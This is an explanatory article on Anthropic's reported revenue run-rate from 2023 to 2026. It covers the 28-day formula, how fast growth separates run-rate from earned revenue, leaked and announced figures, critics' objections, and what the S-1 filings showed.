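# Anthropic's reported revenue run-rate, 2023 to 2026

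## What a revenue run-rate is and how Anthropic calculates it

Anthropic, an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco, sells access to Claude, its family of large language models. Some customers pay a fixed subscription, and others pay for what they use. Since 2023, most public descriptions of the company's size have relied on its revenue run-rate, which is a recent month or so of sales scaled up to a full year. The reported figure rose from about $100 million to about $81 billion at the end of October 2026.

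Outsiders relied on this number because Anthropic was a private company that published no accounts, and they had little else. In July 2026 the newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, counted 999 documents in the database of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that had named Anthropic since January, none of them filed by Anthropic. Several of the company's press releases did give a run-rate. Its public filings began with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated October 26, 2026, the document a company files with the SEC before selling shares to the public.

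Run-rate revenue, also called annualized revenue, is what a company would take in over a year if every month matched the latest one. Reported revenue is the amount a company recognized in a past period under US accounting rules (GAAP). A company that took in $1 billion in the latest month has a run-rate of $12 billion, even if it took in almost nothing before that.

Many writers use a third term, annual recurring revenue (ARR), for the run-rate, which causes confusion. The critic Ed Zitron, for example, defines ARR as one month's income times twelve in Where's Your Ed At's *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*. Strictly, ARR is the yearly value of contracts that are still running, which a firm selling annual software licences can calculate from its signed agreements. Much of Anthropic's income doesn't come with that commitment, because customers who pay by use can use less. Rolfes, interviewed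 in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, called the revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual".

A run-rate is also not a forecast. Reuters, in a report carried in OODA Loop's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion*, described it as a metric that "projects annual performance", but the projection is only multiplication and doesn't require the company to believe that sales will stay flat for a year. In May 2026, Anthropic gave investors an actual forecast of at least $10.9 billion in sales for the quarter ending in June, according to Karen Kwok in *Anthropic’s turbo-growth is only half the AI story*. Kwok, a columnist for Reuters Breakingviews, also warned that definitions of run-rate revenue "can be slippery". One reason is how companies count sales through cloud partners. Anthropic counts them at the customer's full price, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's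 revenue chasm, explained* (2026).

### The formula

Many companies multiply their latest month by 12. Anthropic splits its sales into two streams and treats each differently:

run-rate revenue = 13 × (consumption fees of the last 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscription fees)

Consumption fees depend on how much a customer uses the models. Subscription fees are fixed recurring charges for access to Claude. A customer can pay both. Claude Enterprise, the plan for large organizations, combines a fee per seat with usage charges, according to ProPakistani's *company reportedly spent 500 million on claude in one month* (2026).

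The multiplier is 13 because 13 × 28 = 364, one day short of a year. A 28-day window is exactly four weeks, so it always has the same number of weekdays and weekend days, unlike a calendar month. If a company sold the same amount every day, multiplying February's sales by 12 would annualize 336 days of sales, and multiplying March's by 12 would annualize 372, so its run-rate would appear to jump by 11%. A monthly subscription fee doesn't depend on the length of the month, so multiplying by 12 works for subscriptions.

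Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company collected $200 million in consumption fees over the last 28 days and charges its subscribers $50 million a month. The consumption part of its run-rate is 13 × $200 million, or $2.6 billion, and the subscription part is 12 × $50 million, or $600 million, for a total of $3.2 billion. If usage rises by a tenth over the next four weeks, the company collects $20 million more and its run-rate goes up by $260 million.

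The formula became public through a leak. Kwok reported it in a Breakingviews column, attributing it to "a person familiar with the matter". By March 2026, readers were quoting the formula in a thread that the user latinodev had opened on the discussion site Hacker News. The column gained wider notice when the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted it on his blog on May 31.

The second amendment to Anthropic's S-1, which the regulator accepted on November 10, confirmed the method that Kwok's source had described eight months earlier. Omor Ehsan (2026) describes the amendment in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*.

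That match is decent evidence that Anthropic calculated its 2026 figures in one consistent way, but much weaker evidence about older figures. The run-rates that journalists obtained from unnamed sources in 2023 and 2024 came without a formula, and some may have been a calendar month's revenue times 12, or a rougher estimate. With steady sales, using a calendar month times 12 instead of the 2026 method changes the result by a few percent, and by about 8% at most, which is small compared with the run-rate's several-fold growth each year.

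### What growth does to the number

If a company's sales are flat, its run-rate equals both its past year's revenue and its next year's revenue. Growth makes these figures differ, and Anthropic has grown so fast that they differ widely. In February 2026 Anthropic put its run-rate at $14 billion and said the figure had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years (Willison, 2026).

Suppose sales grow smoothly by a factor of g each year, and call today's run-rate R. The pace of sales t years from now is then R × gᵗ, with t negative for the past. Adding up that pace over the past twelve months, and then over the next twelve, gives:

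revenue in the past year = R × (1 − 1/g) / ln g

revenue in the next year = R × (g − 1) / ln g

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln 10 is about 2.303. With a run-rate of $10 billion and tenfold growth, the past year comes to $10 billion × 0.9 / 2.303, or about $3.9 billion. The next year comes to about $39 billion if the growth continues. If sales stop growing today and stay flat, it comes to $10 billion. The same run-rate goes with quite different histories and futures at other speeds:

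| Growth per year | Earned in the past year | Earned in the next year if growth continues |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Twofold | $7.2 billion | $14.4 billion |
| Threefold | $6.1 billion | $18.2 billion |
| Fivefold | $5.0 billion | $24.9 billion |
| Tenfold | $3.9 billion | $39.1 billion |

These calculations treat the run-rate as the pace of sales on a single day. An actual run-rate averages the last four weeks, so while sales are growing it is slightly below the current daily pace. At tenfold growth a year, correcting for this raises both totals by about 9%, to $4.3 billion and $43 billion.

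The difference between run-rate and total revenue led to a public dispute in March 2026. In a lawsuit against the Department of Defense, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said in a sworn statement that the company's revenue to date exceeded $5 billion. Anthropic's latest run-rate was $19 billion. Zitron added up the monthly sales implied by the successive run-rates and got about $6.66 billion through early March. The flyingpenguin blog post *Where's Ed* used his total, compared the run-rate to a speedometer and total revenue to an odometer, and concluded that the run-rates overstated the business by 25 to 35%.

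The comparison is good, but the conclusion doesn't follow. According to Kwok's source, the sworn figure of $5 billion covered GAAP revenue only from 2023 through December 2025, while flyingpenguin's monthly amounts include $3.5 billion for January through March 2026. Without that $3.5 billion, the sworn figure no longer looks too small.

The growth formula supports the same conclusion. If revenue grows tenfold a year, a company's lifetime revenue is R / ln g, where R is the current run-rate and g is 10, and nine tenths of it comes from the last twelve months. Anthropic's run-rate of $9 billion at the end of 2025 would imply lifetime sales of about $3.9 billion, which is less than the $5 billion. This explanation of the cut-off date rests on one unnamed person, but the two numbers are consistent without any arithmetic trick.

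### Letting one month stand for a year

Growth may not be smooth, and a 28-day window is short enough that a single unusual event can noticeably affect the run-rate. Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (May 28, 2026) cited an AI consultant whose client had recently spent half a billion dollars in one month without setting usage limits on its employees' Claude licences. A follow-up, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), called the spending accidental.

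Willison multiplied the half-billion by 12 and found that this client alone would add $6 billion to the run-rate. Anthropic's own formula gives nearly the same answer. If the spending was all consumption fees and was spread evenly over a 30-day month, about $467 million of it falls inside the 28-day window, and 13 times that is $6.1 billion. If the client then fixed its mistake, as it presumably would, Anthropic would earn half a billion dollars once, but its run-rate would rise by about $6 billion and then fall by about as much over the following four weeks.

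Anthropic's announced run-rate that May was $47 billion, so $6 billion would be roughly an eighth of it. It is unknown whether the $47 billion included any of the client's money, because Axios named neither the client nor the month. The story comes only from one anonymous consultant, and it's safer to treat it as an illustration of the mechanism than as a correction to the figure.

A spike at one customer also affects the run-rate less as the number of customers grows. By September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, and about 250 had brought in at least $10 million, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

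A change that affects many customers at once doesn't average out, and there were signs of one in the spring of 2026. Kwok mentions that Uber's chief technology officer said the company had used up its full-year AI budget by April. Annualizing four months of spending at that pace gives three times what Uber had planned to spend in the year. Not all of that money necessarily went to Anthropic, but any supplier that based its run-rate on those months would have been extrapolating from spending that had already used up the year's budget.

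A longer window dampens such effects but is less up to date. In late May 2026, the four-week method gave $47 billion, while multiplying the revenue Anthropic expected for the June quarter by four gave about $44 billion. Kwok preferred to double revenue for the first half of the year, which combined the $4.8 billion earned in the March quarter with the $10.9 billion expected in the next, and got about $31 billion. All three are fair ways to annualize the same business's revenue. For a fast-growing company, the shortest window will nearly always give the largest number, which is why The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says* describes the run-rate as a metric that flatters the most recent month.

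### The limits Anthropic states in its S-1

In its amended S-1, Anthropic warns that run-rate revenue is not a forecast or a substitute for GAAP revenue, and that actual revenue may differ from it materially. The company calculates run-rate revenue from internal data that no outside party has verified.

It is debatable how much the lack of verification matters. Willison, writing in May before the accounts were public, dismissed the suspicion that Anthropic was making up its numbers. He pointed out that the company had published them while raising money, and that lying to investors who had just put in $65 billion would be securities fraud. This is a strong reason to believe the sales were real, but it doesn't show that the four weeks used to calculate the run-rate were typical.

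Two of the warnings concern what goes into the 28 days. Usage shifts around holidays, and the formula multiplies the shift by 13. The invented company from before collects $200 million of consumption fees in a normal window, or $50 million a week. If usage halves for one holiday week, the company collects $25 million less and its run-rate falls by $325 million, about a tenth, though nothing about the business has changed. The run-rate then rebounds in the window after the holiday, again without any change in the business.

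The run-rate can also include fees from customers whom Anthropic later finds to have broken its usage policies. If Anthropic cuts off such a customer, the run-rate will have included a year of payments from an account that no longer exists. Neither Ehsan nor EconoTimes estimates the size of this effect.

Anthropic also warns that growth in its run-rate will slow, possibly sharply. Slower growth would bring the run-rate closer to the past year's revenue. The run-rate is about 2.5 times that revenue with tenfold annual growth, but only about 1.4 times with twofold growth.

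## Press reports from unnamed sources, 2023 to July 2025: $100 million to $4 billion

The early figures lacked the warnings in the S-1. Until September 2025, nearly every public run-rate figure for Anthropic came from journalists citing unnamed sources. Most of those journalists worked for The Information, a subscription news site covering the technology business.

### Dating the first $100 million

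The first figure emerged while Anthropic was seeking funding. On October 3, 2023, The Information, citing three people with direct knowledge, reported that the company was in talks to raise at least $2 billion from Google and others, days after Amazon committed $1.25 billion. According to McKay's summary in *Anthropic Discussing $2B Funding With Google and Others*, Anthropic had told some investors that its annualized revenue was $100 million, or a little over $8 million a month. It expected monthly revenue of nearly $17 million by the end of 2023, a run-rate of about $200 million, and a run-rate of $500 million by the end of 2024. In late December, The Information wrote that Anthropic had given investors the $100 million figure three months earlier, so the figure describes the business in about September 2023.

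A later chart, in Walker's (2026) *Anthropic Revenue Hit 14 Billion Run Rate by February 2026*, puts the $100 million in January 2023 instead. Peter Walker heads the data team at Carta, a company that manages share records for private firms. The January date can't be right. On February 12, 2026, the day Walker published, Anthropic (2026) said in a funding announcement that less than three years had passed since it earned its "first dollar in revenue". Its first sale therefore came after February 12, 2023, and its run-rate that January was zero. Anthropic (2025) had earlier dated the launch of Claude to March 2023.

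The chart also conflicts with Walker's statement that the run-rate grew more than tenfold a year. He has it reaching $1 billion in January 2025, and going from $100 million to $1 billion in two years is growth of only about 3.2-fold a year. The growth is tenfold if the $100 million belongs to January 2024, so the chart is probably off by a year.

The press figure for January 2024 is also close to the company's own. The most exact early figure comes from an announcement about hiring abroad, in which Anthropic put its run-rate at $87 million at the start of 2024. Reuters' *Anthropic to triple international workforce as AI models drive growth outside US* (2025) covered the announcement that September. Chief executive Dario Amodei rounded the figure up in a mid-2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, saying that the company "went from zero to 100 million in 2023".

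It is unclear why the January 2024 figure, $87 million, is lower than the $100 million that investors had heard about in September 2023. The method of calculation explains very little of the gap, since it changes the figure by only about 2% for a 31-day month. A Christmas lull could explain more. If usage halved for one week out of four, a run-rate made up of consumption fees would fall from $100 million to $87.5 million. But that works only if sales hadn't grown since September, when the company was predicting that they would double. Investors may also have heard a rounded figure, or one that included contracts Anthropic had signed but not yet billed.

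The $87 million figure is the better one to use because Anthropic published it under its own name and gave a date. But Anthropic had an incentive to give a high figure in 2023, to help justify its share price, and a low starting point in 2025, to make the growth since then look faster. The second effect is small, since growth to $5 billion is 57-fold from $87 million and 50-fold from $100 million.

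### The forecasts for the end of 2024

On December 26, 2023, The Information reported that Anthropic expected a run-rate of more than $850 million by the end of 2024, up from an earlier forecast of $500 million. It cited two people with knowledge of the company's finances. Some people close to Anthropic thought even $1 billion was possible, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic 2024 Revenue Could Approach $1 Billion*. Anthropic declined to comment to PYMNTS.

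The Information said it did not know why Anthropic had raised its long-range forecast so much in three months. The increase looks stranger in hindsight, because Anthropic's run-rate was then about $87 million, less than half of what it had predicted for that month. The raised forecast still turned out to be more accurate than the earlier one.

| Forecast given | For | Run-rate forecast | Outcome |
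|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | End of 2023 | About $200 million | $87 million |
| September 2023 | End of 2024 | $500 million | About $1 billion |
| December 2023 | End of 2024 | More than $850 million | About $1 billion |

Three accounts support the $1 billion figure. In March 2025 The Information reported it for the end of 2024, citing "a person who has seen the numbers". In May two people told Reuters that the run-rate had been nearly $1 billion in December. In its September 2025 funding announcement, Anthropic said the run-rate had been about $1 billion at the beginning of 2025. The Information and Reuters did their own reporting, but their sources may have read the same investor update, so their agreement is good evidence of what Anthropic told investors but weaker evidence that anyone had checked the figure.

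For the months in between, Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimated Anthropic's run-rate at $316 million in March 2024 and $800 million that September, according to Asplund's *Claude Code vs. Cursor*. These estimates are hard to reconcile with the company's own figures. Steady growth from $87 million to $1 billion over the year would have put the run-rate at about $160 million at the end of March and $540 million at the end of September. Growth may not have been steady, but the March estimate requires the run-rate to have more than tripled within three months and then taken nine months to triple again.

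The estimates may not be independent of the leaks either. Asplund's figure of 700% growth in the year to September 2024 implies a base of $100 million in September 2023, the same amount The Information reported. Sacra's estimate of $1.4 billion for March 2025 also matches a figure The Information published that month. Sacra's *Anthropic at $316M ARR* gives $22 million for March 2023, the month Claude launched, which is another reason to doubt the figure of $100 million for January 2023.

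### From $1 billion to $4 billion in six months

The Information reported a run-rate of $1.4 billion for early March 2025. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Annualized Revenue Reaches $1.4 Billion* dates the report to March 11. Unusually, the report defined the figure as the past month's revenue multiplied by 12, so Anthropic was taking in more than $115 million a month. It isn't clear whether the definition was Anthropic's or the reporters' own.

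On May 30, Reuters' *Anthropic hits $3 billion in annualized revenue on business demand for AI* (2025) cited two people familiar with the matter, who said that the run-rate had risen from nearly $1 billion in December to about $3 billion. Only one of them said that it had crossed $2 billion around the end of March and hit $3 billion at the end of May. Alex Clayton of the venture capital firm Meritech told Reuters that he had looked at more than 200 software companies that went public and had never seen such growth. Snowflake, a data company, took six quarters to go from $1 billion to $2 billion, while Anthropic took about one. Clayton was not an investor in Anthropic and had no inside knowledge of its sales. He cautioned that the comparison was inexact because some of Anthropic's revenue came from consumer subscriptions.

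The two outlets' figures for March do not fit together easily, because they imply that the run-rate grew 43% in about four weeks, from $1.4 billion early in the month to $2 billion around the end of it. The run-rate had grown 40% over roughly the previous two months, and it grew 50% over the next two.

Some of the jump from $1.4 billion to $2 billion may come from March being longer than February. If the figures were those two months' revenues times 12, the extra days account for an 11% increase, and daily sales needed to rise by only 29%. The date may also be imprecise. With steady growth from early March to the end of May, the run-rate would have passed $2 billion in mid-April, which a source might remember as "around the end of March". Part of the jump was probably real, since Asplund describes an upsurge in usage from coding tools such as Cursor, which had adopted the new model Claude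 3.7 Sonnet.

A month after the Reuters exclusive, The Information reported that Anthropic's run-rate had passed $4 billion. The July 1 report cited sources familiar with the company's finances, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Annual Revenue Reportedly Reaches $4 Billion*. In a newsletter that week, The Information compared the figure with Anthropic's projections for its actual 2025 revenue, $2 billion in the "base case" and $4 billion in the "optimistic case", and called the optimistic projection "well within sight".

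It was reasonable to expect sales of $4 billion in calendar 2025, though that depended on further growth. The reported run-rates, with guesses for January and April, imply sales of about $1.2 billion in the first half. Six more months at a flat annual pace of $4 billion would have added $2 billion, for a total of $3.2 billion. To reach $4 billion, Anthropic needed an average annual pace of about $5.6 billion over the second half.

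By then Amodei was discussing the number openly. In the interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said the run-rate was well above $4 billion and might be $4.5 billion. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*, a profile that draws on an interview with him, puts the run-rate at $1.4 billion in March, $3 billion in May and nearly $4.5 billion in July. The profile doesn't give a source for the March and May figures, so Amodei may have confirmed the leaked figures, or the profile may have copied them.

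### How far to trust the leaks

People who leak a run-rate often have good access to it. Anthropic gave investors the $100 million figure in 2023, and it was still sending them run-rates in its financial updates in 2026, according to a source in Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). Anyone who received such an update could pass on an accurate number without knowing how the company had calculated it.

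The leaked figures were also fairly accurate. Anthropic later confirmed the $1 billion run-rate, and the figure it announced for August 2025, over $5 billion, is in line with the reported $4 billion at the start of July. Of the run-rates reported in this period, only the $100 million conflicts with a figure Anthropic later published.

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI companies' finances, grades credible news reports with inside sources as "Likely" and specific figures from official sources as "Confident" (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025, *AI Companies Documentation*). In *AI Companies*, it also warns against treating any single data point as completely reliable, partly because companies may use different accounting practices.

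That warning applies to Anthropic because the leaks left out details that could change the number. When Reuters reported a $3 billion run-rate in May 2025, it gave no formula and did not say whether sales through cloud partners were counted at the full price customers paid. A source could truthfully give the $3 billion figure without specifying either.

The dates are also vague, partly because sources tend to report round numbers. "Crossed $2 billion around the end of March" gives a fairly exact amount but only an approximate date. Anthropic's run-rate was growing roughly 20% to 30% a month that spring, so a two-week error in the date is equivalent to an error of 10% to 15% in the run-rate.

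The number of outlets carrying a figure is weak evidence of its reliability, because outlets often repeat one another's reports. Reuters' *Anthropic forecasts more than $850 million in annualized revenue rate by 2024-end* (2023) attributes the forecast to The Information, as do PYMNTS and SiliconANGLE's *Generative AI startup Anthropic reportedly on track to deliver $850M* (2023), so all four outlets relied on the same two unnamed people. The $3 billion figure spread in the same way. The Decoder's *Anthropic triples revenue to $3 billion*, for example, cites Reuters. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it hit a $30 billion revenue run rate* (2026) and Patience's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) both list $87 million for January 2024 and $1 billion for December 2024 without giving a source.

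Some outlets that repeated these reports mistook the run-rate for revenue already earned. In October 2023, The Decoder's *Anthropic aims to raise $2 billion in new funding* stated that Anthropic had so far "generated $100 million in annual revenue". The company had made its first sale less than eight months earlier. Even if it had sold at a rate of $100 million a year ($8.3 million a month) from the first day, it would have earned less than $65 million in total. PYMNTS likewise described the $4 billion run-rate of July 2025 as "yearly revenue", when Anthropic had probably earned a little over $1 billion so far that year.

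Fundraising may have influenced when the figures came out. The $100 million figure appeared during talks over a valuation of at least $20 billion, which McKay calculated was 200 times the run-rate. The $1.4 billion figure came out in the same month as a new valuation of about $61.5 billion. Founders and existing shareholders gain when a record figure reaches the press around a funding round, and they have no reason to tell reporters about a flat month. The published series may therefore consist of the company's better months, even if each figure is accurate.

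At the end of July 2025, The Information reported another leaked run-rate, of nearly $5 billion, in an article on Anthropic's next funding round. The company had first sought $3 billion and might now raise $5 billion at a valuation of $170 billion, according to a person who had spoken to its executives. In September Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, and it published the run-rate itself.

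## Company announcements and the leaks between them, August 2025 to September 2026

On September 2, 2025, Anthropic announced its $13 billion Series F funding round and said in the same post that its run-rate was over $5 billion by August, up from about $1 billion at the start of the year. It updated the figure in three more posts over the next nine months. The posts in February and May 2026 announced its Series G and Series H funding rounds, and the April post was about a deal with Google and Broadcom for computing chips.

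Unlike the leaked figures, those on Anthropic's own website come from a named company, but they aren't much more informative otherwise. None of the four posts defines run-rate revenue or gives the exact days it covers, and the wording ("over", "surpassed", "crossed") mostly sets a minimum. The February post is the most precise, because it gives $14 billion as of the day it was published.

Anthropic had a reason to publish its run-rate while it was raising money. Investors valued the company at about 37 times its run-rate in the Series F, 27 times in the Series G and about 21 times in the Series H in May. Even at the Series H ratio, an extra $1 billion of run-rate corresponded to about $20 billion of valuation.

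### From $5 billion to $65 billion

The next figure after August came from Anthropic but was published in the press. Reuters' *Anthropic aims to nearly triple annualized revenue in 2026, sources say* (2025) reported that the company said in October 2025 that its run-rate was "approaching $7 billion this month".

On January 22, 2026, TBPN Digest's *Anthropic hits $9B revenue run rate in 2025* (2026), a summary of a technology talk show, reported a run-rate of $9 billion for the end of 2025. Anthropic confirmed the figure in April as "approximately $9 billion". TBPN Digest counted it as a shortfall because Amodei had suggested that revenue would grow tenfold a year, and it had grown about ninefold in 2025.

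Three weeks later, Anthropic announced a run-rate of $14 billion and said it had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. Both descriptions of the latest year can be right, because the multiple depends on the starting month. The Information had reported $1.4 billion for early March 2025, and the run-rate was presumably a bit lower in February, so growth to $14 billion was slightly more than tenfold. The claim makes less sense for the earliest of the three years, which began before Anthropic's first sale.

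According to Zitron's *AI Is Really Weird*, Amodei gave the next figure, $19 billion, on March 3. On April 6 Anthropic (2026) put the run-rate at more than $30 billion. Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, then looked for a company in any industry that had increased its revenue as fast at that size without acquisitions, and found none, according to his Axios article *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026). On May 28 Anthropic said that the run-rate had "crossed $47 billion earlier this month".

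Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft S-1 on June 1. Companies preparing to sell shares usually say little in public, and the next figure came from another leak. On August 17, Bloomberg reported that the run-rate had passed $65 billion at the end of July. Reuters followed the same day with a story, carried by Cyprus Mail, that cited one person familiar with the matter.

Bloomberg had also seen documents showing preliminary revenue of more than $11.5 billion for the June quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO*. Documents are better evidence than one person's memory, but Bloomberg and Reuters may have relied on the same update, since Reuters' source said Anthropic had shared the $65 billion figure with investors. The Next Web advised treating such selectively shared figures as "directional rather than definitive".

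These figures are close enough together in time to show how the pace of growth changed. The table's dates of mid-August for the $5 billion figure and mid-May for the $47 billion figure are assumptions, since Anthropic gave only the months.

| Period | Run-rate | Growth per 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August to end of December 2025 | $5 billion to $9 billion | 14% |
| End of December to February 12, 2026 | $9 billion to $14 billion | 36% |
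| February 12 to March 3 | $14 billion to $19 billion | 62% |
| March 3 to April 6 | $19 billion to $30 billion | 50% |
| April 6 to mid-May | $30 billion to $47 billion | 41% |
| Mid-May to end of July | $47 billion to $65 billion | 13% |

The rates are rough because most of the figures are minimums. The summer slowdown doesn't depend on the guess about May, though. Even if Anthropic crossed $47 billion as late as May 28, growth fell from 30% per 30 days before that date to 16% after it.

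### Claude Code and the customer counts

Some of the same sources also give a run-rate for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, whose revenue is already included in the company's run-rate. Anthropic put Claude Code's run-rate at over $500 million in September 2025, about 10% of the company's total. One of Reuters' unnamed sources later put it at nearly $1 billion, or about 14%, and Anthropic put it at over $2.5 billion in February 2026, or about 18%.

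In February Anthropic also said that Claude Code's run-rate had more than doubled since the beginning of 2026, so it had started the year below about $1.25 billion. It had therefore grown by roughly a quarter between mid-October and the end of the year, then doubled in the next six weeks. Claude Code accounted for at least a quarter of the growth in the company's run-rate from $9 billion to $14 billion.

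Anthropic's customer counts also depend on annualizing. More than 500 business customers were each spending over $1 million "on an annualized basis" in February, and more than 1,000 in April. If Anthropic applied its usual formula, a customer paying by use qualified after spending about $77,000 in 28 days. A customer could spend that much in one busy month, so the doubling is weak evidence that the number of committed large customers had doubled. It also doesn't independently support the $30 billion figure, since bigger bills would raise both numbers.

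### How the targets turned out

Anthropic's internal goals for 2026 turned out to be much too low. In October 2025, two people told Reuters that the company was on track for a $9 billion run-rate by the end of the year, which it reached. Its goal for the end of 2026 was $20 billion in the base case and up to $26 billion in the best case. The run-rate rose from $19 billion on March 3 to more than $30 billion on April 6, passing both goals almost nine months early.

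Bloomberg reported a newer target on June 1. Anthropic had told investors that its run-rate would pass $50 billion "by the end of next month" (Fiegerman, 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*, carried by Fortune). Given the publication date, "next month" means July, and The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* names July explicitly. The run-rate turned out to be over $65 billion, at least 30% above the target.

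A target of only $50 billion by the end of July is odd for a company that was already past $47 billion in May and growing by about 40% a month. Bloomberg may have been repeating a line first written in May, in which case "next month" meant June. Anthropic may also have given investors the target before it crossed $47 billion, or chosen one it was certain to beat.

The Next Web reported in a subheading that Anthropic passed $50 billion on the day it filed, but the article describes $50 billion as a target for July. The subheading is probably a mistake.

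### Doubts about the $30 billion

The April figure drew the most detailed criticism. It implied that monthly sales had risen from $750 million at the end of December to $2.5 billion, which Zitron found suspicious. One of his reasons was the sworn $5 billion figure, though a December 2025 cut-off probably explains it. His other reasons concerned where the new money came from.

He accused Anthropic of "cherry-picking four-week windows" in which new models had temporarily pushed up usage. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on February 17. His criticism is reasonable for the $19 billion figure, because the 28 days to March 3 include both launches. But the 28 days to April 6 began on March 10, three weeks after the Sonnet launch.

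Zitron's own usage data also don't look like a launch spike. They come from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies, and count tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies bill. Opus 4.6 processed 524 billion tokens there in its first week and more than a trillion in the last week of March. If the launches had caused a brief surge, usage should have fallen by then.

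Zitron instead concludes that if Anthropic really did take in $2.5 billion in a month, it was mostly because its existing products had become more expensive to use. He thinks the new models used nearly twice as many tokens as the old ones for the same tasks. They could also take in a million tokens at once, up from 200,000. In his example, a developer loads a 350,000-token codebase, asks the model to find a bug, and then asks how to fix it. Each question sends the whole codebase, which at the price he quotes, $5 per million input tokens, costs $1.75 before any discount.

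OpenRouter's totals can't show whether more people used Claude or each person used more tokens, because either would raise them. Even if Zitron is right, the customers still paid, so his explanation would only be a reason to doubt that the sales would last.

The same goes for his example of Meta. The Information had reported that Meta's employees competed on an internal leaderboard of AI use and used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which it calculated could cost as much as $900 million if every token went through Opus 4.6. Zitron thought $300 million was more reasonable. Multiplied by 12, those amounts come to $10.8 billion and $3.6 billion, or 36% and 12% of a $30 billion run-rate. Both are guesses, since the employees also used other companies' models and Meta may have had a discount. But some employees reportedly left AI agents running for hours just to climb the leaderboard, and a manager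 could end such spending in a day.

Zitron also objected to Anthropic counting cloud sales at full price and recording the cut taken by Amazon, Google or Microsoft as an expense. This method makes the run-rate larger, but it can't explain why the run-rate more than tripled in about three months, unless Anthropic counted its December sales differently.

Including cloud partners' shares in Anthropic's figures matters more for comparisons with OpenAI, which leaves its partners' shares out, as the technology analyst Evans (2026) noted. In April, Peers, in *Anthropic’s Revenue Growth Suggests OpenAI Is Overvalued*, took Anthropic's $30 billion run-rate to mean that it had overtaken OpenAI, which had just reported $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. If cloud partners had kept a fifth of all Anthropic's sales, the two companies would have been level. Partners handled only some of the sales,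 so Anthropic was probably ahead, but by less than $6 billion. By August, the reported figures were $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI, and partners would have needed to keep 38% of all Anthropic's sales to close the gap.

In May, Zitron suggested a more serious distortion in Where's Your Ed At. He guessed that large customers were paying for a year's tokens in advance and that Anthropic was booking the money at once. If Anthropic booked a $50 million prepayment in one 28-day window, the formula would add $650 million to the run-rate, which would be badly misleading. Zitron gave no evidence that Anthropic did this.

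Zitron also added up the monthly sales implied by the run-rates for the first quarter of 2026 and got $5.25 billion, about 9% more than the reported $4.8 billion. He acknowledged that selective choice of the periods used to calculate the run-rates could explain the gap. Because the gap is so small, large invented sales are unlikely.

### What a company statement can prove

Defenders of the figures relied mainly on the law. Willison added to his point about securities fraud that the S-1 would expose any false number. Evans made the same argument and expected audited accounts "soon enough". Anthropic submitted its draft S-1 only four days after it announced the $47 billion, so anyone who invented that figure would have had to expect to be found out within months.

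Willison's argument applies less well to the April figure than to the others, because Anthropic published the $30 billion in its post about chips rather than in a funding announcement. This probably matters little, since investors who put in $65 billion seven weeks later would have seen the figure.

Fraud law does much less to deter a company from publishing a true figure at a favorable time than from publishing a false one. Peers accepted the $30 billion figure, but he still complained that such updates were "not exactly what investors need to know". He wanted both companies to go public sooner so they would have to disclose their finances properly.

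Willison and Zitron were partly arguing about different things. Willison argued that the figures were accurate, and his case is convincing. Zitron's better points were about whether the spending would continue, which no announcement could have proved in April. The later figures weaken those points, because a temporary surge in February and March would not have left the run-rate at more than twice the April level by the end of July. Zitron, too, expected the S-1 to settle the matter.

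### The claim of $100 billion

In September 2026, social media posts said The New York Times had reported that Anthropic's run-rate had passed $100 billion. The attribution is unconfirmed, and the figure is almost certainly wrong. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's amended S-1 puts the run-rate at about $81 billion on October 31, up from about $71 billion a month earlier. If it had passed $100 billion, it would have had to fall by more than a quarter within weeks to match the filing.

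The company's sales for the quarter also suggest that its run-rate was below $100 billion in September. Anthropic told investors on October 14 that its revenue from July through September was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026). A run-rate of $65 billion at the end of July implies sales of about $5.5 billion that month, and a run-rate of $100 billion for September would require about $8.2 billion. That would leave only $3.1 billion for August, so sales would have had to fall by almost half in August and then nearly triple in September.

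The posts may have presented a forecast as fact, as The Next Web's subheading did with the $50 billion target. The $100 billion figure was certainly circulating, for example in the headline of Muppidi's article for The Information, *How Anthropic Could Hit $100 Billion in Annualized Revenue This Year*. It was a reasonable forecast, since the run-rate would reach $100 billion in the second half of December if it kept growing as fast as it did in October.

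## What the securities filings show about the run-rates

Anthropic made its S-1 public on October 26, 2026, which let outsiders compare the run-rates with accounts for the first time. The filing covered 2023 through the first half of 2026. Some of the numbers had already leaked through drafts and investor pitches, as Nolan noted in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added results for the September quarter on November 2, and a second amendment added a run-rate on November 10.

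The first version left out the September quarter, and some people accused Anthropic of hiding it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought this unrealistic because the quarter had ended only 26 days earlier. He expected the results in the next amendment, and they appeared there five days after he wrote. Revenue was $16.956 billion, slightly higher than the $16.8 billion figure Anthropic had given investors in mid-October.

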